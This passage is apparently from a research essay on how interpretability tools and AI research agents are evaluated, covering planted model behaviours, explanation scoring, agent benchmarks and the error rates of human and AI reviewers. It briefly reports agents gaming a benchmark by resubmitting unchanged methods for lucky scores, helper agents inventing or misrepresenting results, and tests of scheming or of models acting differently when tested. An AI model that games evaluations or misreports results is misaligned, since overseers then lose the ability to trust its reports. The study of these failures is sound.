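These results are among the strongest for any interpretability tool, but they may be due more to how the models were trained than to the tool. Minder and colleagues suspect that the models overfitted to a narrow set of examples. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces.

That remedy doesn't always work. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless behaviours in small models, including a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. Mixing in unrelated data made activation oracles clearly less successful in two of eight comparisons and clearly more successful in two. It made little difference in the other four.

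How the team trained the behaviour into the model mattered more. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time on average in models that the team trained directly. The rate was 10.8% when the team blended the behaviour into the model's normal training, which is probably closer to how real models acquire unwanted behaviours, and 16.3% when the model learned the behaviour by imitating another trained model's outputs. Repeating the training with the examples in a different order changed the results little, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

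Planting can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that 80 of the Pando models had lost some of their general chat ability, scoring on average 86% as high as the original model. Retraining these models on pairs of better and worse answers restored much of that ability, and the logit lens tended to improve most on the models that had recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it fits the results for 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues, where the logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge.

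Researchers therefore can't just discount scores on planted cases by a fixed amount. A better test is to plant flaws using several training methods and check that the models otherwise behave normally. Even this can't establish which method best represents a flaw that nobody planted.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested interpretability tools on odd behaviours that models had picked up by themselves. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a computer program containing a function whose parameters, named "max" and "min", didn't work as a maximum and a minimum. Gemma misreported the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. The names caused the error, which appeared in only 1 of 30 responses after an AI investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

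The team collected many such experiments and used them as test questions. Another AI model reads the original conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and estimates the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. The team finds the correct answer by making the edit and running the original model again. An edit counts as a cause if it changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as a non-cause if the change is 15 points or less.

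Activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in prose, did not improve the predictions. This was true for both models studied and for predictors from three companies. The tools' outputs usually included the behaviour and the part of the prompt in question, but hardly ever how the two were related. The prose descriptions contained the causal link in only 0.6% of cases where an edit changed the behaviour.

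The same kinds of tools do better on planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this is because a secret word, for example, stands out by appearing in the activations but nowhere in the conversation. A natural behaviour often depends on something already in the prompt, so nothing in the activations looks out of place.

The test covers only tools that read activations. The team excluded patching and steering because changing the model comes close to running the experiment the predictor is supposed to forecast. Anyone can also answer the test's questions more directly by editing prompts, and a complete investigation costs about $1 to $2. Interpretability would be more valuable for questions where no simple edit isolates the cause, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. But nobody has the correct answers to those questions, so there is little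 reason to trust a tool on them if it fails on the easier ones.

### Scoring a description by its predictions

Another approach is to test a description on the feature itself. In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2, and scored them as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads passages of text along with the neuron's activation at each token, and writes a short description of what activates the neuron.
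2. A model that sees only the description and some text predicts the activation at each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Suppose GPT-4 describes a neuron as responding to "words for snowy weather". The numbers below are invented.

| Token | snow | blizzard | flour | the | car | sang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 8 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
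| Predicted activation | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.88, even though the description misses one of the three words that activate the neuron. Perhaps the neuron responds to white, powdery things. If the sample had contained "lamp", with an activation of zero, instead of "flour", the correlation would have been 0.985 and nobody would have had a reason to look further.

This can easily happen when researchers choose passages that activate a neuron strongly and leave out those that activate it weakly. The choice of dataset matters too. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a critical essay in AI Frontiers, describes a 2021 study of a neuron in BERT. The sentences that activated the neuron most in one dataset had a clear theme, but those that activated it most in another dataset were quite different.

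Many newer methods replace the predicted activations with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a feature is active in a given passage. This is simpler but can be misleading if half the test passages activate the feature. Suppose a model using a description correctly classifies 90% of the active passages and 90% of the inactive ones, but in ordinary text the feature is active in only one passage out of 1,000. Among 100,000 ordinary passages, the model will correctly pick out 90 of the 100 active ones and wrongly pick out 9,990 inactive ones, so fewer than 1% of the passages it picks out will activate the feature.

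Even a perfect prediction score would not show how a feature affects the output. In the invented patching example, a description of activation u would predict u perfectly, although later layers do not use it. Heap and colleagues also found high scores for features in randomised models, so a high score does not show that a feature came from training.

In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez argues that an explanation should instead be judged by whether it helps an expert notice that the model is wrong. For example, a doctor might learn that a model attributed a patient's tiredness to iron deficiency because the deficiency is common at that age, and know that this assumption doesn't hold for the patient. Researchers could measure how many errors doctors catch with and without the explanation. This test would be closer to the purpose of many explanations, though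 Barez presents it as a research agenda, not a finished system.

It would also depend on the experts being right. In another of Barez's examples, a patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight. The model suggests a lung infection, and the proposed system flags that the model has neglected jet lag. But jet lag doesn't cause shortness of breath. A blood clot in the lungs does, and long flights raise the risk of one. If a doctor accepted the correction, the explanation would pass the test even though the patient would be worse off.

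### Comparisons with simpler methods

Practical tasks avoid some of these problems because the result doesn't depend on how anyone words an explanation. If researchers claim to have found a feature for harmful requests, they can use it as a filter, count its mistakes, and compare it with a filter built without interpretability research.

Google DeepMind made such a comparison for sparse autoencoders, which did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. In March 2025 its researchers announced that they were giving this line of work a lower priority. AI Frontiers presents the decision as part of a pattern in which interpretability findings cause excitement but don't last:

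- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determined a model's decision. A 2020 study found that the maps barely changed when researchers randomised some of the model's layers.
- In 2023 DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, uses for one task. The components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

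The essay concludes that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and that the field should get fewer resources. It recommends studying patterns across many neurons instead, an approach its author has worked on. The examples support the complaint that researchers often announced findings before doing simple checks, but they are weaker evidence that no findings last, because a list of failures omits the findings that survived.

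In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies with a list of successes. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for analysing image classifiers to find a classifier with state-of-the-art results. The discovery of induction heads led to better designs for another type of language model, and work on causal abstraction improved steering methods. Potts also counts less formal studies of how networks behave, such as those that led to language models handling longer texts. Including these studies makes it easier to argue for interpretability, because critics mostly have a narrower kind of research in mind.

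Potts, who works on interpretability, concedes that he still has no safety success story to offer. In 2025 GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, agreeing with and flattering its users. As far as the public knows, people noticed this from the model's behaviour and corrected it through training and a new system prompt, without finding a circuit that caused it. He writes that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely mainly on behavioural testing in the near term and treat interpretability as a long-term investment.

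The results from 2026 are mixed. The gradient methods in Pando were most useful when a model's own explanation was false or untrained, the situation auditors worry about most. But this doesn't strengthen the case for sparse autoencoders, and gradient methods are closer to the older tradition of measuring which inputs matter.

A tool's usefulness for debugging is harder to score, because there is often no record of how long the work would have taken without it. The developers of natural-language autoencoders described four problems or puzzles that their tool had helped to explain. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because some of its training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Karvonen and colleagues found that Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour alone. The explanations may well be correct, and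 the tool may have helped to choose between several guesses, but the cases don't show that anyone needed the tool to think of the explanations.

### Useful tools and correct explanations

A practical score is objective once people have agreed on the task, and a computer can often calculate it in minutes. It shows clearly whether a finding is useful for a particular purpose, which is what a pragmatist wants to know, but not necessarily whether the explanation is true.

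A correct explanation can perform worse than a simple baseline on a practical task. A baseline for detecting harmful requests may have learned from thousands of labelled examples, while a sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels. If the autoencoder divides harmful requests among several features, each may correspond to something real in the network and still be a poor filter by itself. DeepMind's result is a good reason not to use sparse autoencoders to detect harmful requests, but it doesn't refute every description of a feature.

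An incorrect explanation can also score well. Suppose researchers label a feature "harmful intent" when it really responds to the names of dangerous chemicals. If 90% of the harmful requests in their test mention such chemicals and none of the harmless ones do, the feature will catch 90% of the harmful requests without a false alarm. The score is accurate for that test, and a company that receives similar requests might be happy to use the feature as a filter. But the filter will miss a request for help with a burglary and may block a student's question about laboratory safety.

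Testing requests like these two, on which the descriptions disagree, would reveal the wrong label in seconds. But as with the XOR networks, someone first has to think of the rival description.

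## What checking costs imply for handing interpretability to AI agents

AI agents can propose rival descriptions and run the tests, so letting them do both is an obvious way to speed up interpretability. Several groups have built research agents for this purpose. How much these agents speed up the field depends on how often they are right and how much work it takes others to check their findings.

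### An agent that explains circuits

Haklay and colleagues gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 six circuits, ranging from 8 to 64 heads, that human researchers had already explained in print. They told the agent which components belonged to each circuit, and it had to work out what each component did. It read the results so far, wrote three to five hypotheses, chose the next experiments, and repeated this until it settled on a description. It could patch activations, read attention weights, apply the logit lens and write new test sentences. It made 6,382 tool calls in total, about 14 for each analysis of a component.

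To score each description, GPT-5 picked the closest match among the published descriptions for that circuit. The agent did fairly well but seldom matched the experts completely. Claude did about as well in a much simpler baseline, where it described the component in one pass from a fixed batch of experimental results. Letting the agent design experiments therefore brought no consistent gain.

Matching the published answer is weak evidence of research ability. Without running any experiments, Claude could list the heads in GPT-2 small's circuit for the Mary and John task and their functions, so it had evidently learned the answer in training. For a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, it guessed an algorithm close to the published one. Memory can't explain everything, because accuracy on the Mary and John task fell sharply once shuffled values made up more than 70% of each experimental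 result. Below that level the noise made little difference, perhaps because Claude remembered the answer or perhaps because it could still see the pattern. Some published answers were also doubtful, such as the label on head 2.6, so the agent could lose points for a correct answer.

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that doesn't use published answers. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. The team swaps the weights that determine where two heads attend, then separately the weights that determine what they copy, and averages the two effects to get a distance between the heads. A grouping of heads is good if each head is closer to its own group than to any other. The score for one head is

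(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is its average distance to the rest of its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. A head with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5 scores 0.6. For GPT-2's Mary and John circuit, the experts' groups averaged 0.21, the agent's 0.03 and random groups −0.28.

The swap test needs only computing time, but it scores the groups without checking their descriptions. An agent that sorted the heads correctly but described every group wrongly would still get a perfect score. The test's scores also only partly match the experts' judgments. The experts' groups for one circuit scored just 0.02, and in Pythia-160M the groupings with better scores were no closer to the published ones. Either the experts' groups or the test could be wrong.

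### Newer agents and where they fail

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested their agent, HyVE, on 84 of the InterpBench transformers. These have planted mechanisms and no well-known published explanation, so the agent was less likely to be recalling an answer. HyVE observes a component, proposes a role for it and tests the proposal by intervening on the network, with up to three attempts per component. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it identified a circuit's overall task correctly in 83% of cases, but its descriptions of single components scored only 0.59 out of 1.

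The stronger models were good at forming hypotheses. In a sample that the team rated by hand, nearly all of their hypotheses followed from what they had observed. The models had more trouble testing their hypotheses. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code worked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 93% of its attempts, but its plans more often left part of the hypothesis untested.

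Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code without HyVE's fixed procedure. It identified the overall task as often as HyVE did with the same model, but comparing only the final answers would not show how it reached them. It intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in the remaining four it inferred the task from example inputs and outputs without loading the network.

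Success on planted circuits was also a poor predictor of success on a natural one. For a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B, human judges rated eight of ten descriptions correct when HyVE ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, six when it ran on GPT-5.4, and only one when it ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini did worst because it often treated signals that were only correlated with the answer as causes of it.

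Newer models make similar mistakes. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents to find the best sparse autoencoder feature for a concept, such as Portuguese text, among 131,072 features of a Gemma 2 model. The best agent, running on Kimi K3, scored 65.8 overall, while features chosen by experts scored 85.6. The agents came close to the experts at finding features that respond to the right texts. They did much worse than the experts at finding features that make the model produce the concept, where the best agent scored 31.5 and the experts 57.8.

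Some of the agents' tests could expose a wrong label. Claude Opus 5 found a feature that activated at about 33 on sentences about cats. It then tried the phrase "copycat killer", got 44, and rejected the feature because it was detecting the letters and not the animal. When looking for a Portuguese feature, the same model wrote matching sentences in three languages, but submitted a feature that was more active on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). Agents with models that do better on a general index of ability tended to score higher, so the gap will probably narrow.

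*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also automates the checking. One agent proposes a mechanism and another runs the experiments. A third checks that the reported numbers come from completed runs and that supported conclusions still hold when the method, data or model changes. GPT-5.4 provides a separate review.

In one project, Mechanist reported that Pythia-1B has "belief heads". For example, a prompt might say that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. The model should answer "Los Angeles" when asked what James believes and "New Jersey" when asked where the final is. Zeroing one head cut accuracy on questions about what someone believes from 86% to 34%. Zeroing three other heads cut accuracy on the factual questions from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on the belief questions to 100%.

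Pythia is public, so anyone can rerun these ablations. But the figures alone also fit a simpler explanation, in which the first head copies the place name from the prompt and the other three suppress the copying. Justifying the word "belief" would require a case where the two explanations predict different results, such as a story where the reader has to infer James's belief because it is never stated.

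### Research with and without a score

Agents do better when a computer can score their results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 train small models to avoid ten faults, including deception and flattery. An agent proposed a training method and applied it for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then tested the model on three to five benchmarks whose questions the agent never saw.

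Each improvement was measured as a share of the improvement possible on that benchmark, and the score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that achieved 60% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would score (0.6 × 0.6 × 0)^(1/3) = 0. This kept agents from concentrating on the easiest benchmark. The program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

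For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents didn't know about. Human researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea. Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison, since the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had independent random errors in their scores, the top score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. The hidden benchmark is better evidence because the agents couldn't pick methods that happened to score well on it by luck.

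A monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of those 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. The true share may be higher, since the monitor ran on the same model as the agents.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions that no program can score, one from each of two unpublished papers, and asked authors from both papers to review the agents' work. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect that a model's data no longer resemble its training data. Both require a researcher to decide what would count as an answer, though neither is about circuits.

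The agents, again running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use per question. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem themselves. The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Another attempt at that question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

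Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their team had publicly doubted that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. But both studies used the same model, so the different outcomes probably reflect the tasks more than the agents' general ability.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, so experts reliably agree on the answer, while a fuzzy task lacks such criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed.

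Interpretability includes both crisp and fuzzy tasks. Measuring how strongly head 2.6 attends to the previous token is crisp, but deciding whether it should be called a previous-token head is fuzzy. Deciding whether fifty findings together show that a model is honest is also fuzzy, and people may well be bad at it.

### How many accepted findings are true

A simple model shows why the error rate of the check matters so much. Let p be the share of an agent's findings that are true, s the share of true findings that the check accepts, and f the false-acceptance rate. The share of accepted findings that are true is then

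ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Suppose agents produce 1,000 findings a week, of which 200 are true (p = 0.2), and the check accepts 180 of the true ones (s = 0.9). If it also accepts 5% of the 800 false ones (f = 0.05), that adds 40 false findings, and 82% of the accepted findings are true. If it accepts 30% of the false ones (f = 0.3), that adds 240, and the share drops to 43%.

These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for interpretability findings in general. The table keeps s at 0.9 and varies the others.

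| Share of findings that are true (p) | True share of accepted findings, f = 0.05 | True share of accepted findings, f = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 43% |
| 0.8 | 99% | 92% |

The first and last rows correspond to HyVE's results on the Llama circuit, where one of ten descriptions was correct with Gemini and eight of ten were correct with Claude. When an agent is right eight times in ten, even a careless check does little harm. But ten descriptions of one circuit are too few to establish that p will stay at 0.8, and it could fall if agents turn to harder questions or submit more guesses.

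A lax check can also make agents appear to improve if they are measured by how many findings pass review. With p = 0.2, raising f from 0.05 to 0.3 nearly doubles the number of accepted findings, from 220 to 420, but all 200 additional findings are false.

Human review takes far more time than most teams have. The experts in the MechEvalAgent study took an average of 2.2 hours per project. If agents produced 1,000 findings a week, reviewing each week's findings at that rate would take 2,200 hours, or 55 people working forty hours each. A full review would probably take longer, because the experts followed a checklist and didn't have to come up with rival explanations.

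A team of ten reviewers could check about 180 findings a week. With p = 0.2 and f = 0.05, they would accept about 33 true findings and 7 false ones. If the agents doubled their output without becoming more accurate, those numbers would stay the same and the backlog of unchecked findings would grow.

### What sets the pace

If every finding came with a proof like those for S5, checking would hardly slow anyone down. At the S5 verifier's speed, 1,000 runs would take less than 15 minutes. Its error rates were good too, since it accepted 45 of the 55 networks that seemed to fit the explanation (s ≈ 0.82) and none of the others. People would still have to read each theorem to see whether it matches the claim. At ten minutes each, that would take 167 hours, about a week's work for four full-time reviewers. The pace would then depend mostly on how quickly agents could find explanations and turn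 them into proofs, so better agents would speed up the field almost directly. But few claims about language models come in this form.

If checking were like experimental biology, better agents would help much less. At the cancer project's cost per experiment, 1,000 replications a week would cost $40 million a week. Proposing ten times as many ideas would add almost nothing, because the speed of laboratory work would limit progress, though agents could still help by choosing which ideas to test.

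Most interpretability findings fall between these cases, because rerunning the experiments takes little human time but interpreting them takes a lot. Suppose rerunning accounts for 1.2 of the 2.2 hours and software takes it over completely. The remaining hour of judgement per finding would still require 25 full-time reviewers. That number will fall only if each judgement takes less time or fewer findings need one.

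This suggests handing over different parts of the work at different speeds. An agent that measures the effect of every head on a thousand tasks produces results that software can check. If the same agent also names the heads, somebody has to review the names, which can easily take longer than writing them.

### The arguments for and against delegation

Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that evaluation is easier than generation, so people can direct AI research that they couldn't have done themselves. The earlier dispute over Wentworth's post was about whether this is true in general. Even if it is, it may not be enough for delegation. A person may well review a finding in less time than they would have needed to produce it, but AI agents may produce findings faster than people can review them.

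Chen and colleagues estimated that an agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, and they paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, a 2.2-hour review costs as much as 82 hours of an agent's work, not counting processors for the experiments. Evaluation can therefore be the most expensive part of the process even when people find it easier than generation.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), recommends starting with work where experiments or formal methods provide feedback. The results so far support this, since agents succeeded on Chen's benchmarks and failed on Kirgis's open questions. In the model's terms, he recommends starting where f is low and a check takes little human time.

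Interpretability can look more suitable for this approach than it is. Every claim comes with experiments, but they may give feedback on only part of the claim. Mechanist's ablations could have refuted the claim that certain heads affect answers about belief, but they gave much less feedback on whether those heads represent belief. A developer who follows Carlsmith's advice would have to sort claims by what their experiments could refute, rather than treat the whole field as a safe place to start.

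Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that relying on AI systems to solve alignment is too dangerous. They are less pessimistic about using AI for interpretability, because good interpretability work is comparatively easy to recognise. The unified account of S5, with its guarantees, is an example of such work.

But the ability to recognise good work gives a high s, not the low f needed to reject bad work. If reviewers recognised every true finding (s = 1) but still accepted 30% of the false ones, the true share of accepted findings would rise only from 43% to 45%. The two earlier accounts of S5 also looked good enough to pass peer review. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is strongest for findings that come with surprising, successful predictions. A field could accept only those, but it would then have to reject many modest but true findings.

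Bowkis and colleagues are the most pessimistic about f. They argue that training agents to satisfy human reviewers removes only the mistakes those reviewers notice. A reviewer who catches 95% of today's errors might catch a far smaller share of next year's. The fall from 82% to 43% shows how large this effect could be, even if the agents never intend to deceive anyone.

They also expect agents to make mistakes that people don't think to look for. In their example, an agent tests whether a model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model. A human researcher probably wouldn't do that, so a reviewer might not check file names.

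Findings can also all be wrong together if they share an assumption. Suppose ten findings each have a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, that chance is 20%. In interpretability, the assumption might be that features are linear, or that a particular sparse autoencoder describes the model well. A reviewer who reads the findings one at a time could judge each correctly and still be far too confident in the findings as a whole.

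The evidence on today's agents is somewhat less worrying than this argument suggests. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to game the evaluation. They did find five cases of a helper agent inventing or misrepresenting results, but the main agents caught all five. Still, studies like these can count only the errors that somebody noticed, and Bowkis and colleagues are worried about the errors that nobody notices.

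Their argument is also weaker for interpretability than for the overall judgement that a new AI system is safe. They point out that science usually corrects its mistakes through repeated testing, but alignment researchers can't safely deploy a dangerous system to see what happens. People who study a circuit in an existing model can test it as often as they like, and a wrong label on a head will probably be discovered if other work depends on it. That protection is missing if a company uses many such findings to approve a system before anyone has tested them.

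### Whether AI reviewers share the blind spots

If people can't review 1,000 findings a week, AI reviewers could do some of the reviewing. Suppose an AI reviewer with f = 0.3 and s = 0.9 reads everything first and passes 420 findings on to human reviewers with f = 0.05 and s = 0.9. This reduces the human reviewers' work from 2,200 hours to 924.

The accuracy of the result depends on whether the AI reviewer and the people make the same mistakes. If their errors are independent, people accept 162 true findings and 12 false ones, so 93% are true. If the 40 false findings that would fool the people all fool the AI reviewer too, all 40 get through and only 80% of the accepted findings are true, slightly below the 82% that people achieve alone. The AI reviewer still saves them more than half their time.

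AI reviewers certainly share errors with one another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. A standard formula for the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where r is the average correlation. For ten judges this gives 3.5, the same number that Hossain and colleagues report. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies, so buying a second opinion from another company helps less than one might hope.

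Other tasks show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the same formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of multiple-choice tests in which two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models choosing independently among equally tempting wrong answers would agree 33% of the time.

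Even a different kind of AI judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of model and found that both erred in the same places. Some of this overlap may come from the human ratings used as the correct answers, because raters can disagree or follow unwritten conventions.

None of these studies measured whether AI reviewers and human experts miss the same errors in interpretability research. The MechEvalAgent study gives some reason for optimism, since the AI system and the experts each found failures that the other missed. But most of those failures concerned code, records and statistics, so the results are weaker evidence about whether people and AI systems overlook the same rival explanations.

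Favouritism seems to be a smaller problem. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in real papers and used three AI judges to decide whether AI reviewers had found them. The judges did not favour reviewers built on their own company's models enough to inflate the results. Even without favouritism, though, two models can miss the same error.

The number of errors an AI reviewer finds depends heavily on its instructions. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted 145 errors in papers and asked two models for ordinary reviews, which caught only a small fraction of them. Adding one sentence that told the models to verify the content roughly doubled the number they found. A fluent review is therefore no evidence that the reviewer checked anything. Neither model was among the leading models of 2026, so newer ones may find more errors.

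An agent also has to act on criticism. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they gave too much weight to the one lenient outside tool. Since both papers were bad, nobody can tell whether the stricter reviewers recognised this or would have rejected any paper, in which case both their f and their s would be zero.

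Human review is a modest standard to meet. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

Laboratories that plan to rely on AI reviewers can estimate f by mixing findings they know to be false into the queue. If reviewers accept 5 of 100 planted findings, the estimate is 5%, with a standard error of about 2 points. Human reviewers would need 220 hours to check all 100, at 2.2 hours per finding. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a harder version, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a body of research and another team tries to find them with AI help. Both methods could underestimate f if the planted errors are easier to notice than the ones agents make naturally.

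AI reviewers can contribute experiments as well as verdicts. Several models may approve a label because they share a mistake. But if one of them proposes a sentence on which two labels predict different activations, the labels can be tested against the network's actual activations, which don't depend on what the reviewers believe. "Copycat killer" was a test of this kind. People would still have to watch for misread results, as with the feature for Portuguese that was more active on English. But if the agent reports both numbers, it takes a second to see that 4.50 is more than 3.81.
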